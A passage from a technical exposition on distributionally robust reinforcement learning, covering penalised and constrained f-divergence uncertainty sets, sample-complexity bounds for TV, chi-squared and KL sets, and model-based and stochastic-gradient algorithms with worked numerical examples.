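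In an MDP, the best λ can be close to zero for several reasons. If the worst row of a χ² set gives every outcome positive probability, the best λ is ½√(Var/σ), where Var is the variance of the next state's value under the nominal row. It is therefore small when the possible next states have nearly the same value, and zero when the transition is deterministic. Q-learning also commonly starts from a table of equal entries, for which the best λ is zero everywhere. The best λ is also zero in KL sets of radius log(1/p_min) or more, which is the worst-path case that Wang, Bastian and colleagues describe.

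Theorists have dealt with this in different ways. Namkoong and Duchi replaced the dual with a game in which the adversary keeps an explicit weight for every data point. In an MDP, the adversary would need a weight for every next state of every state-action pair, which would take as much memory as the transition kernel. *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) modifies the problem so that λ has a positive lower bound. *ORVIT* (2025), a paper on robust reinforcement learning, assumes such a bound for KL sets. That assumption fails wherever an action has only one possible next state, as many actions in simulators and software do.

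TV uncertainty sets avoid the problem. In their formula the expectation is already on the outside, and the slope with respect to η is 1 − σ for a sample worth more than η and −σ for one worth less, so its size never exceeds 1. However, the agent must know V_min. It can find V_min in a table of values, but it may never see it in samples of the row in question.

### Charging the adversary for divergence

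Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation*, remove the unstable variable by fixing it in advance. In their penalised form, the adversary may choose any kernel, but it pays λ times the divergence from the nominal one. Sinha and coauthors had already made the same change in supervised learning. The value of a policy becomes

V^{π,λ}(s) = min over P of E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) + γλ D_f(P(· | s_t, a_t), P⁰(· | s_t, a_t)) ) | s₀ = s ]

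A large λ makes divergence expensive, so the adversary stays close to P⁰ and the agent behaves almost like an ordinary one. A small λ makes it more cautious. The Bellman equation for the optimal penalised values is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min over p of { Σ_s′ p(s′) max_a′ Q(s′, a′) + λ D_f(p, P⁰(· | s, a)) }

Yang and colleagues prove that the right-hand side is a γ-contraction and that its unique solution gives the best penalised value. The dual has the same form as before, without the term in σ:

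Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ max over η of { η − λ E₀[ f*((η − max_a′ Q(s′, a′))/λ) ] }

The only remaining unknown is the dual variable η. The agent stores one value of η for each state-action pair, so it needs only twice the memory of a Q-table. Yang and colleagues build a Q-learning algorithm on this equation.

Fixing λ bounds the slopes, though the bound grows as λ shrinks. For the χ² penalty, Yang and colleagues show that the best η lies between −λ and 2/(1−γ) + 2λ. Within that range, at γ = 0.9, the slope from one sample has magnitude at most 1 + 10/λ. This bound is 3 at λ = 5 but 101 at λ = 0.1, so an agent that needs strong protection, and therefore a small λ, still has to learn from noisy gradients.

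The penalised form also gives a guarantee for every kernel, whereas a policy's robust value gives one only for kernels in the uncertainty set. Under any kernel, the policy's expected return is at least its penalised value minus the total discounted penalty for that kernel, so the guarantee weakens as the divergence grows.

### Robustness as a penalty on variance

For the χ² penalty, the worst case often has a simple formula. Let m be the mean of the next state's value under the nominal row. Minimising Σ pV + λχ²(p, p⁰) over rows that sum to 1 gives

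p(s′) = p⁰(s′) [ 1 − (V(s′) − m)/(2λ) ]

The adversary shifts probability from each outcome above the mean, in proportion to how far above it lies, towards the outcomes below. Substituting this row back lowers the expectation by Var/(2λ) and adds a charge of Var/(4λ), so the penalised worst case is

m − Var/(4λ)

In the three-outcome example, the mean is 8.2 and the variance is 0.7 × 100 + 0.2 × 36 − 8.2² = 9.96. With λ = 5, the worst row is almost the same as in the χ² set of radius 0.1. It lowers the expectation to 7.20, and the penalty adds back 0.50, giving 7.70. At a χ² divergence of 0.2, the penalised guarantee is 7.70 − 5 × 0.2 = 6.70, slightly below the true worst case of 6.79.

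The formula holds as long as no probability becomes negative. The best outcome is 1.8 above the mean, so λ must be at least 0.9. For smaller λ, the formula would have the adversary take more probability from the best outcome than that outcome has. At λ = 0.3 the formula would give −0.1, which is worse than the worst outcome, while the correct answer is 2.7.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, use this kind of expansion for smooth f-divergences in general. When λ is large, the penalised worst case is close to the mean minus Var/(2λf″(1)). The subtracted term is Var/(4λ) for χ² and Var/(2λ) for KL. They explain this variance penalty by noting that when outcomes are widely spread, a small error in their probabilities can change the expectation a lot, so reducing the spread makes a decision less sensitive to a wrong model.

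In a portfolio problem with 50 months of data on ten assets, Gotoh and colleagues estimated that a moderate penalty reduced the variance of the investor's utility by 42% and its mean by only 0.07%. That problem involved a single decision, whereas an MDP applies the penalty at every step. If each transition has variance v, the penalties add up to γv/(4λ(1−γ)) over a policy's lifetime, so a λ that has a mild effect on one decision can have a severe effect over a long horizon.

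The χ² penalty depends on variance, so it also penalizes unexpectedly good outcomes. Reflecting the example about its mean gives next states worth 6.4, 10.4 and 16.4, with the same probabilities. The mean and variance do not change, and the χ² penalty at λ = 5 again gives 7.70, even though the rare outcome is now a windfall rather than a disaster. The KL penalty also responds to skewness, so it gives different values for the two cases: 6.83 for the rare disaster and 7.49 for the rare windfall. A designer who mainly fears rare failures therefore has a reason to prefer KL.

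### How a penalty corresponds to a radius

Yang and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the penalised form to the original one. For any radius σ > 0 and any given distribution of starting states, some penalty λ > 0 makes the optimal penalised value equal to the optimal robust value, and every λ > 0 also has a matching σ. The proof shows that both values range continuously between the nominal value and the value when the adversary can always choose the worst possible next state. By the intermediate value theorem, each form can therefore reach any value that the other reaches.

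*Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* (2024) describes the two versions as equivalent based on this result, with λ and the radius inversely related. The theorem supports a weaker claim, that a matching λ exists and that the match holds on average over the chosen starting distribution. It gives no way to compute that λ.

The three-outcome example shows why a penalty with a single λ usually cannot match the χ² set from every state. As long as no probability reaches zero, a χ² set of radius σ lowers the expectation by √(σ·Var), and the penalty lowers it by Var/(4λ). The two reductions are equal when λ = ¼√(Var/σ), which depends on the variance. At σ = 0.1, the matching λ is about 2.5 for the three-outcome action and about 0.11 for the customer-service agent's live query. With λ = 2.5 everywhere, the penalty lowers the live query's expectation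 only from 0.98 to 0.978, whereas the χ² set would lower it to 0.936.

A penalty that gives the same optimal value as an uncertainty set can still lead to a different policy. Suppose the agent can choose between the three-outcome action and a safer one whose next state is worth 8.4 or 6.4 with equal probability (mean 7.4, variance 1). Under a χ² set of radius 0.1, the three-outcome action has a worst case of 7.20 and the safer action 7.08, so the agent takes the three-outcome action. The best penalised value equals 7.20 only at λ ≈ 1.26. At that λ, the safer action is worth 7.20 and the three-outcome action 6.23, so the agent takes the safer one.

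*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) defines the constrained and penalised forms as separate models, each with its own Bellman equation, which is more accurate than calling them equivalent. A designer who has chosen a radius to guard against a particular change cannot simply convert it into a penalty, because finding the λ that gives the same value would require first solving the constrained problem that the penalised form was meant to avoid.

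## The model-based route: estimate the transitions, then plan

The dual form needs only expectations under the nominal row, and the most direct way to get them is to estimate the row. For each state-action pair, the learner asks a generative sampler for N next states and records how often each one comes up:

p̂(s′ | s, a) = (number of draws that returned s′) / N

Together these frequencies form the empirical kernel. The learner centres an uncertainty set of the chosen radius on it, as if it were the nominal kernel, and runs robust value iteration. Each pass replaces every entry of the table:

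Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ min over p in U^σ(p̂(· | s, a)) of Σ_s′ p(s′) max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

The learner computes each minimum using its dual form. After the last pass, the policy takes the highest-valued action in every state. Shi and colleagues analyse this method for TV and χ² sets, and Wang and colleagues do so for KL sets.

Suppose 100 draws for the three-outcome action (values 10, 6 and 0, nominal probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1) return the outcomes 66, 22 and 12 times. The empirical mean is 7.92. For a TV set of radius 0.1, the best dual variable is η = 10, so the estimated worst case is 7.92 − 0.1 × 10 = 6.92, compared with a true worst case of 7.20. The typical error is about 0.3 for 100 draws and about 0.03 for 10,000. With a KL set, the estimate is still too high on average, as it was with one or two samples, but this bias shrinks as N grows.

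The draws do not depend on the radius, so a designer who is unsure how much shift to expect can use the same stored kernel to plan for several radii or distance measures.

### Planning error and sampling error

The learned policy can fall short of the best robust policy because value iteration stopped too early or because the empirical kernel differs from the nominal one. More passes of value iteration reduce the first error. If the table starts at zero, then after T passes it is within γ^T/(1−γ) of the exact solution for the empirical kernel. Shi and colleagues show that acting on a table with error e loses at most 2γe/(1−γ) in value. At γ = 0.99, about 1,450 passes bring this loss below 0.01, and every 230 more divide it by ten. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, 1,450 passes take about 14.5 million searches over a single number, which a computer can handle easily and which require no new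 samples.

Only more draws reduce the sampling error. The proof by Shi and colleagues bounds two parts of it, the error in the empirical kernel's estimate of the true optimal robust policy's value and the error in its estimate of the chosen policy's value. The second is harder to bound because the learner uses the same draws to choose the policy and to estimate its value. Draws that happen to make a policy look better than it is also make the learner more likely to choose it.

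### TV sets can need fewer samples than ordinary learning

For TV sets, Shi and colleagues prove that the total number of samples sufficient for accuracy ε is of order

SA / ( ε² (1−γ)² max{1−γ, σ} )

leaving out logarithmic factors. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no other method can improve on this rate for all MDPs. Ordinary learning needs SA/((1−γ)³ε²). At γ = 0.99, σ = 0.1 and ε = 1, ignoring constants, this works out at about 10⁶ samples per state-action pair for ordinary learning and 10⁵ for the TV objective. For radii up to 1−γ, which is 0.01 here, the two rates are the same.

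The saving comes from a limit on how far apart robust values can be. Let V_max and V_min be a policy's highest and lowest robust values. Whatever the agent does, the adversary can send it to the lowest-value state with probability σ. Since rewards are at most 1,

V_max ≤ 1 + γ [ (1−σ) V_max + σ V_min ]

Subtracting V_min from both sides and dropping a negative term leaves

V_max − V_min ≤ 1 / (1 − γ(1−σ))

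The right-hand side is 9.2 at σ = 0.1 and 100 at σ = 0. It equals the shortened effective horizon found earlier for deterministic transitions, but the inequality also holds for random transitions. Shi and colleagues use a slightly looser bound, 1/(γ max{1−γ, σ}).

A smaller range means less noise in the samples. Call the range H. In a state near the top of the range, the expected value of the next state can be only about 1 lower, because one reward has to make up the difference. The agent can therefore fall from top to bottom only about once in H steps, and the variance of the next value is around H, not H². A state in the middle of the range can have a larger variance, but a big jump from there lands near one end. So N draws leave an error of about √(H/N) per step, and these errors add up over 1/(1−γ) steps. Setting the total equal to ε gives

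N ≈ H / ( (1−γ)² ε² )

This is 10⁶ for H = 100 and 10⁵ for H = 10.

The shorter horizon only partly explains the robust agent's sample requirement. An ordinary agent with an effective horizon of 9.2 steps would need about 770 samples per pair, while the robust agent needs 100,000. The robust agent's requirement still depends on the full 100 steps because the adversary keeps returning the agent to the lowest-value state, where it can make the same mistake again.

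The tenfold reduction in samples comes from holding robust and ordinary learning to the same absolute error. An error of 1 is 1% of the ordinary range of 100, but about 10% of the robust range. Estimating the robust values to within 1% of their own range requires an ε of about 0.1, and the TV objective then needs 10⁷ samples per pair, ten times as many as ordinary learning needs to get within 1% of its range. The reduction also relies on a common radius. If the radii differ between state-action pairs, as the customer-service agent required, the argument above bounds the range using only the smallest radius. If that radius is 0.02, the bound is 34 instead of 9.2.

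The constants also matter. The TV proof in the supplement to Shi and colleagues' paper ends with a factor of 1,508 in the error bound, and the number of samples grows with the square of that factor, about 2.3 million. Proofs of this kind are designed to get the powers of 1/(1−γ), σ and ε right, so the resulting figures aren't a reliable guide to how much simulator time is needed.

### χ² sets can need many more

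For χ² sets the comparison goes the other way. Wang and colleagues cite an upper bound of

SA / ((1−γ)³ ε²) × [ 1 + max{σ, √σ} / (1−γ) ]

and a lower bound with σ in place of max{σ, √σ}. With the same settings as before, the requirement lies between about 1.1 × 10⁷ and 3.3 × 10⁷ samples per pair, at least eleven times the figure for ordinary learning. The gap between the bounds closes for radii of 1 or more.

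Robust learning needs extra samples because of rare events. If an action fails with a small probability p, a χ² adversary can raise this to about p + √(σp). At σ = 0.1, a failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts becomes one in about 300. The learner estimates p with an error of about √(p/N), and the square root in the adversary's formula turns this into an error of about ½√(σ/N). Unlike the error in ordinary learning, this one doesn't shrink as p gets smaller. If a failure lowers the value by 1/(1−γ), and errors add up over 1/(1−γ) steps, then reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of σ/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples, which is the extra term in the lower bound.

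A TV adversary can raise the same failure probability from p to p + σ, so an error in p causes an equal error in the raised probability.

Equal radii in different distances allow different amounts of shift, so comparing sample bounds at the same radius does not show which set needs fewer samples for the same protection. At radius 0.1, a TV set allows the live query's success rate to fall from 98% to 88%, while a χ² set allows a fall only to about 93.6%. To include the fall to 88%, the χ² radius must be 0.51, which raises the bounds to between 52 and 72 million samples per pair. For an action that succeeds half the time, a ten-point fall requires a χ² radius of only 0.04, which gives between 5 and 21 million. The χ² set still needs more samples than the TV set in both cases, but these figures describe the hardest MDPs of a given size, and a particular task may need far fewer.

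### KL sets and rare transitions

Early sample bounds for KL sets contained a factor of exp(1/(1−γ)), which at γ = 0.99 is about 10⁴³. Later proofs removed it, so it reflected the mathematics available at the time and not the difficulty of the problem. Wang and colleagues have the tightest bounds so far. For radii below 1, their upper bound is of order

SA / ((1−γ)³ ε²) × [ 1 + min{ e^(σ/p_min), √σ/p_min, 1/p_min } + √σ/(1−γ) ]

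Their lower bound, for radii from 1−γ up to log(1/p_min), is of order

SA / ((1−γ)³ ε²) × max{ 1, σe^σ/(1−γ), σ²(1−γ)/p_min }

The table shows how many samples each of the three distances requires at γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, in millions per state-action pair. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, and the KL column uses p_min = 0.02, the value for the customer-service agent. Ordinary learning needs 1 million in every case.

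| Radius | TV | χ² (lower to upper bound) | KL (lower to upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2 to 11 | 1 to 13 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 11 to 33 | 11 to 48 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 51 to 72 | 82 to 107 |

At these settings, Wang and colleagues prove their lower bound only for ε below about 0.02. The lower KL figures therefore show how the requirement scales, but they are not proven minimums at ε = 1. At radius 0.1, the previous best upper bound would have given 5 billion.

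When the radius is smaller than both (1−γ)² and p_min, the KL problem needs no more samples than ordinary learning, up to logarithmic factors. At γ = 0.99, the radius must therefore be below 0.0001, which means the live query's success rate can fall only from 98% to 97.8%.

The bounds depend on p_min because a KL adversary can make a rare event far more likely. At radius 0.1, it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million failure to about 1.2%, whereas a χ² adversary with the same radius can raise it only to about 0.03%. The estimated kernel therefore needs to include the failure, but 100,000 draws will miss it about nine times in ten. The empirical kernel then gives the failure zero probability, as does every kernel in the KL set centred on it, so the planner overestimates the action's robust value. A TV set avoids this because it also includes kernels that give probability to transitions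 absent from the draws.

It is still partly unknown how strongly the number of samples required depends on p_min. At radius 0.1 and p_min = 0.0001, the upper bound is about 3.2 billion samples per pair, while the lower bound is 11 million and does not yet depend on p_min. At p_min = 10⁻⁶, the lower bound does depend on p_min and rises to 100 million, so events that rare do increase the number of samples required. But the upper bound is then more than 3,000 times the lower bound. Wang and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity to p_min explains some of the poor performance of robust methods in practice. That is plausible for tasks with many rare transitions, but a bound for the hardest MDPs cannot show that it happens in ordinary ones.

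At a radius of log(1/p_min) or more, the agent plans for the worst possible path and needs far fewer samples. Wang and colleagues show that the problem becomes identical to worst-path reinforcement learning, for which an earlier paper had established a total sample requirement of order SA/p_min, regardless of the accuracy ε. The learner only needs to find out which next states are possible, because their frequencies no longer affect the answer. If an outcome has probability 0.02, 342 draws leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing it. Just below that radius, the upper bound at ε = 1 is about 5 billion samples per state-action pair.

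### Long-run average reward

Some agents run indefinitely, and their owners care about the long-run average reward per step. The bounds for this objective depend on the span instead of the effective horizon. The span is the largest difference the starting state can make to total reward, measured relative to the long-run average. An agent that recovers from any setback within 20 steps has a span of at most about 20.

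When the objective is average rather than discounted reward, the adversary may be able to cut the environment into disconnected parts, so that the long-run average depends on where the agent starts and the standard average-reward Bellman equation fails. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and Si, 2025) gives the first finite-sample guarantee for this setting. It assumes that under every policy the effect of the starting state soon wears off in the nominal environment, and it keeps the radius small enough that the adversary cannot undo this. For KL sets and a family that includes χ², the number of samples needed is then of order SA t²/ε², where t is the time the effect takes to wear off. One of the paper's two algorithms solves a discounted problem with γ close to 1, chosen because a lower γ would distort the objective and a higher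 one would amplify the sampling error.

For TV sets, Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, found upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithms. They assume that under any policy and any kernel in the set, the agent ends up in one group of states that it keeps revisiting. Let H₀ be the span of the nominal problem and H_σ that of the robust problem. Robustness lowers the best achievable average reward by at most σH₀. If that is smaller than the tolerance ε, the learner can solve the ordinary problem and ignore the adversary, and the number of samples per pair is of order min{H₀, H_σ}/ε². For smaller tolerances it is of order

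( min{H₀, H_σ} + σH_σ² ) / ε²

With σ = 0.1, H₀ = 10 and H_σ = 100, the new term raises the requirement to about 100 times that of ordinary learning. This cannot happen if every state-action pair has the same radius, because the adversary can then always send the agent to the worst state with probability σ, so H_σ is at most 1/σ. Yang and colleagues let the radius vary between pairs, with σ as the maximum, and prove that any combination of H₀ and H_σ can then occur. Separate radii gave the customer-service agent the right policy, but in a long-running task they can greatly increase the requirement for learning the policy.

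The assumption in both of these papers fails if an agent can sit idle in either of two states, because under a policy of idling it never leaves the state it started in. Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, need only the weaker condition that, apart from states the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy, each state is reachable from every other under some policy. For TV and Wasserstein sets, any positive radius is enough, so the nominal environment need not meet even this condition. They also cover s-rectangular sets. Estimating the best robust average reward takes on the order of SA H_σ²/(p_min ε²) samples, and finding a near-optimal policy takes on the order of SA H_σ²/(p_min² ε²). At p_min = 0.02, the bound for finding a policy is therefore 50 times the bound for estimating the reward. They have no matching lower bound,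 so a better proof may narrow the difference. The square of the span is already avoidable for small TV radii under the stronger assumption of Yang and colleagues.

### When the sampler is wrong

All these bounds assume that the draws come from the nominal kernel. A simulator built from an old log may differ from the training environment, and more draws then give a more accurate estimate of the wrong kernel. Suppose each row of the simulator's kernel is within TV distance β of the true nominal row. By the triangle inequality, any deployed row within σ of the true nominal row is within σ + β of the simulator's row. If the designer knows β, enlarging the radius to σ + β restores the guarantee.

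If the designer does not enlarge the radius, the error from the simulator mismatch can easily exceed the sampling error. The mismatch changes each worst-case expectation by at most β times the range of robust values, and these changes add up over the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, a mismatch of one percentage point (β = 0.01) can make a policy's robust value wrong by up to about 9, so reducing the sampling error to 1 achieves little.

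χ² and KL sets are more sensitive to a wrong centre. Suppose the live query really succeeds 98% of the time, the designer wants protection against a fall to 88%, and the simulator has a success rate of 99.5%. The TV radius needed rises from 0.10 to 0.115, the KL radius from 0.12 to 0.27, and the χ² radius from 0.51 to 2.66. A designer who keeps the χ² radius of 0.51 gets a set that stops at 94.5%, while the TV set of radius 0.10 still reaches 89.5%.

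A small number of real draws can reveal such a mistake, but simulated draws cannot. On average, 300 queries to the real database produce six failures if the success rate is 98%, but only one or two if it is 99.5%.

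## The model-free route by stochastic gradients

The model-based route must store an estimated kernel. Yang and colleagues avoid this by solving the penalised form and learning its one remaining dual variable, η, alongside the Q-table. Their algorithm finds η by stochastic gradient ascent, taking small uphill steps along slopes estimated from single samples.

The gradient steps also replace the exact dual solution that an earlier model-free algorithm needed at every update. In a talk on the method, *Model-free Approaches to Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Yang (2023) said the earlier algorithm's limitation was that no one knew how much computation those solutions required.

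### The double loop

Write h(η, v) for the contribution η − λ f*((η − v)/λ) that a sampled next state of value v makes to the dual objective. For the χ² penalty it is

h(η, v) = v − (η − v)²/(4λ) if v ≤ η + 2λ, and η + λ otherwise

The average of h over the nominal next states, at the best η, is the penalised worst-case expectation. To estimate it, the algorithm uses a generative sampler and repeats these steps:

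1. Fix the current Q-table, and with it the value V(s′) = max_a′ Q(s′, a′) of every state.
2. For each state-action pair, draw T′ next states one at a time. After each draw, move η by a small step size times the slope of h at the sampled value.
3. Draw one more next state s′ for each pair and use the resulting η in a single Q-learning update with learning rate β:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − β) Q(s, a) + β [ r(s, a) + γ h(η, V(s′)) ]

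The update changes the values, so the best η changes too, and the next round begins with another T′ draws for every pair.

For the χ² penalty, the slope of h with respect to η is (v − η)/(2λ) when v ≤ η + 2λ, and 1 otherwise. The earlier three-outcome example has next-state values 10, 6 and 0, with nominal probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and λ = 5. If η starts at 0, the three possible samples give slopes of 1, 0.6 and 0. The mean slope is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.82, so η tends to rise. The mean slope reaches zero at η = 8.2, which is the nominal expectation.

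Even at η = 8.2, individual samples keep moving η, because their slopes are 0.18, −0.22 and −0.82, which cancel only on average. The step size therefore has to shrink for η to settle. With a step size of 2λ/t′ at the t′-th draw, each step moves η by (v − η)/t′, which makes η exactly the running average of the values sampled so far. In this example, the inner loop therefore estimates a mean. The typical error in η is about 1 after 10 draws and about 0.3 after 100.

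Deterministic transitions are not a problem once λ is fixed, because the best η is the value of the only possible next state, which one sample is enough to find.

At η = 8.2, the three samples contribute about 9.84, 5.76 and −3.36 to the Q-learning target. Their mean is 7.70, the penalised value found earlier. If the algorithm skipped the inner loop and left η at 0, the mean would be 4.34.

The extra draw in the third step matters because h subtracts the squared distance between η and the sampled value. If η is the average of T′ draws and the algorithm evaluates h on a new draw, the expected squared distance is Var × (1 + 1/T′), where Var is the variance of the next state's value. If it instead reuses the draws that set η, the expected squared distance is Var × (1 − 1/T′). The penalty in the example should be 0.498. With T′ = 10, it averages 0.548 with a new draw and 0.448 with reused draws.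 With T′ = 1, reusing the draw removes the penalty, so the target is the same as in ordinary Q-learning.

An unfinished inner loop thus makes the agent slightly too cautious. In this example, stopping after ten inner steps has the same average effect as finishing the optimisation with λ at about 4.5 instead of 5. This error is safer than the upward bias of a plug-in estimate, but it can still change which action looks best, because it most lowers the estimated values of actions with widely spread outcomes.

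### Three sources of error

The target in the third step differs from the one an agent would use if it knew the solution. Yang splits the difference into three parts. Write V for the current values, V⋆ for the true optimal penalised values, and E₀ for the expectation under the nominal row. Then

h(η, V(s′)) − max over η′ of E₀[h(η′, V⋆)]

is the sum of

- h(η, V(s′)) − E₀[h(η, V)], the sampling noise from using one next state;
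- E₀[h(η, V)] − max over η′ of E₀[h(η′, V)], the error from stopping the inner optimisation early;
- max over η′ of E₀[h(η′, V)] − max over η′ of E₀[h(η′, V⋆)], the error carried over from the current values.

Sampling noise has mean zero because each update uses a freshly sampled next state. Small learning rates average the noise out, as in ordinary Q-learning. By the same contraction argument as before, the carried-over error is no larger than the largest error in the current values, and the discount factor shrinks it in every update.

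The inner-optimisation error is the new difficulty. It is never positive, so it doesn't average out, and more Q-learning updates cannot remove it. Suppose it lowers every target by up to b before discounting. If the table's error settles at e, then e can be as large as γ(e + b), which gives

e = γb/(1 − γ)

In the three-outcome example, ten inner steps leave a shortfall of 0.05 per target, which can therefore grow to 0.45 at γ = 0.9 and to about 5 at γ = 0.99. The agent has to choose T′ large enough to keep b below roughly (1−γ)ε. Yang likewise says that Q-learning needs a nearly unbiased target, which only a nearly optimal η supplies.

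Yang and colleagues need two assumptions to bound this error for a general f-divergence. The best η must lie in a bounded interval, which limits how far the search must go, and the dual objective must be smooth, so that a small change in η has only a small effect. The χ² penalty satisfies both, with η between −λ and 2/(1−γ) + 2λ. A KL penalty is harder because its slopes contain an exponential. At γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, a single sample's slope can reach about e¹⁰, or 22,000, compared with 11 for χ².

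### What the nested loops cost

Under the general assumptions, the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the tolerance ε multiplies the number of samples by 16, compared with 4 in ordinary Q-learning. The growth is this fast because the outer loop needs on the order of 1/ε² updates to average out the sampling noise, and each update needs its own inner loop, which takes on the order of 1/ε² draws to bring the dual variable close enough to its optimum.

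For the χ² penalty, Yang gives the bound in full:

[ SA / ((1−γ)⁵ ε²) ] × [ max{ λ², 1/(λ²(1−γ)⁴) } / ((1−γ)² ε²) ]

leaving out logarithmic factors. The first bracket counts outer updates over all state-action pairs, and the second counts inner steps per update. This uses an inner step size proportional to λ/√t′ and an outer learning rate of 1/(1 + (1−γ)(t+1)) at update t.

The second bracket follows from a standard bound for stochastic gradient ascent on a concave function. After T′ steps with suitable step sizes, the shortfall is at most about W·G/√T′, where W is the width of the search interval and G is the largest slope a sample can produce. W is of order 1/(1−γ) + λ and G is of order 1 + 1/(λ(1−γ)), so their product is of order max{λ, 1/(λ(1−γ)²)}. Requiring a shortfall below (1−γ)ε and solving for T′ gives the second bracket.

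The next table evaluates the bound at γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, a tolerance of 10% of the largest possible value. The outer loop needs 100,000 updates in every case. The last column shows a bound that Yang and colleagues prove for the same penalised problem when the learner estimates the kernel and plans with the estimate. All figures omit constants and logarithms.

| λ | Inner steps per update | Total samples per pair | Samples per pair with an estimated kernel |
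|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 million | 400 billion | 40,000 |
| 1 | 1 million | 100 billion | 10,000 |
| 5 | 40,000 | 4 billion | 2,500 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1 billion | 10,000 |
| 20 | 40,000 | 4 billion | 40,000 |

With an estimated kernel, the number of samples needed grows only as 1/ε². Yang and colleagues prove that any method needs at least order SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples on the hardest problems once λ is at least of order 1−γ. Here that is 1,000 samples per state-action pair. The penalised problem is therefore about as hard as an ordinary one, and the extra factor of 1/ε² comes from the nested loops or their analysis.

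Much of it seems to come from the analysis. The bound W·G/√T′ covers any concave function, but the χ² objective is a parabola when λ is large, so the running average has a shortfall of Var/(4λT′), which shrinks as 1/T′ rather than 1/√T′. At γ = 0.9 the values lie between 0 and 10, so the variance is at most 25. With λ = 5, about a dozen inner steps are then enough to keep the accumulated inner error below 1, compared with 40,000 in the table. The faster rate also means that T′ needs to grow only as 1/ε, which would bring the total down to 1/ε³.

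The outer factor is also somewhat loose, since it contains the fifth power of 1/(1−γ) and the fourth is enough for ordinary Q-learning. The growth of the bound for λ above 1/(1−γ) also looks like a by-product of the proof. A larger λ makes the agent more like an ordinary one, which needs no dual variable, but it widens the interval the proof allows for η. For λ above 1/(2(1−γ)) the best η is always the nominal mean, so an algorithm that searched only between the lowest and highest possible values would avoid the problem.

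For small λ, the growth matters more because the slopes do scale as 1/λ and the same error in η causes a larger loss. An error of 1 causes a loss of 0.05 at λ = 5 but 0.25 at λ = 1.

### Learning from a single trajectory

The double loop needs a generative sampler because it draws T′ outcomes of the same action in the same state before moving on. An agent on a single trajectory sees only one outcome per visit. Yang and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm without an inner loop. Each time the agent visits a state-action pair, it uses the observed transition to update that pair's η and Q-value, leaving all other entries unchanged.

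The values change while the dual variable η is still converging, which shifts its optimum, so η must adapt quickly compared with the values. Yang and colleagues prove convergence under two further conditions. First, the behaviour policy must visit every state-action pair, and the effect of the starting state must die away at a steady rate. Second, the dual objective must be locally strongly concave, meaning that near its maximum it curves downwards at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. Without this curvature, the slope would hardly change near the optimum, so a noisy estimate of it would give little information about how far η still had to move.

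For the χ² penalty the curvature condition is mild. The curvature equals the probability that the next state's value is below η + 2λ, divided by 2λ. At the optimum the mean slope is zero, so the average of (η + 2λ − V(s′))₊ must equal 2λ. Since this quantity never exceeds 1/(1−γ) + 2λ, the outcomes that count must have a total probability of at least 2λ/(1/(1−γ) + 2λ). The curvature is therefore at least

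1 / ( 1/(1−γ) + 2λ )

which is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and λ = 5, even if some of the transitions are very rare. The condition can only be local, however. When η is more than 2λ below every possible next value, each sample has a slope of exactly 1 and the objective is a straight line.

The error in the Q-values after t steps is then of order t^(−1/3) for the χ² penalty. Ordinary Q-learning achieves t^(−1/2), as Jiao and Li point out. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many steps, compared with four times for ordinary Q-learning. Reaching error ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ steps, which is still better than the double loop's 1/ε⁴, because curvature speeds up the search for η and both updates use every transition.

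A rough calculation shows where a cube root can come from. Suppose the values use a learning rate of about 1/t and the dual variable η uses a larger one, t^(−a), with a between 0 and 1. Sampling noise leaves an error of about t^(−a/2) in η. The values also move by about 1/t at each step, so η lags behind its target by about t^(−(1−a)). A larger a reduces the noise but increases the lag, and both are about t^(−1/3) when a = 2/3.

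The same calculation suggests that the algorithm may converge faster than the theorem implies. Near the optimum, the loss in the target is proportional to the square of the error in η. An error of t^(−1/3) in η therefore produces a loss of about t^(−2/3), which is smaller than the t^(−1/2) sampling noise of ordinary Q-learning. This argument is heuristic and leaves out the interaction between the two updates.

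Jiao and Li convert the result into a bound on the length of the trajectory:

[ 1 / (μ_min⁹ ε³ (1−γ)⁹) ] × [ 1/(1−γ)⁶ + t_mix³ ]

μ_min is again the share of steps spent on the least-visited pair, and t_mix is the time it takes for the starting state to stop mattering. Suppose an agent visits 20 state-action pairs equally often, and t_mix is well below 100. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the bound is about 5 × 10²⁶ steps, compared with 200,000 for ordinary Q-learning. If the agent visits one pair ten times less often, the robust bound rises by a factor of a billion. The theorem proves that the method converges and gives the rate in t, but the bound is too large to be useful in practice. Jiao and Li's own algorithm, which drops the dual variable and works for TV uncertainty sets, reduces the dependence on μ_min to the first power.

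### Keeping the radius

The penalised form leaves a designer who has a particular radius in mind without a way to choose λ. *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps the radius and also learns from one trajectory. For a χ² set, solving for λ by hand leaves an objective in η with a square root around an expectation. Its slope is

1 − √(1+σ) × E₀[(η − V)₊] / √( E₀[(η − V)₊²] )

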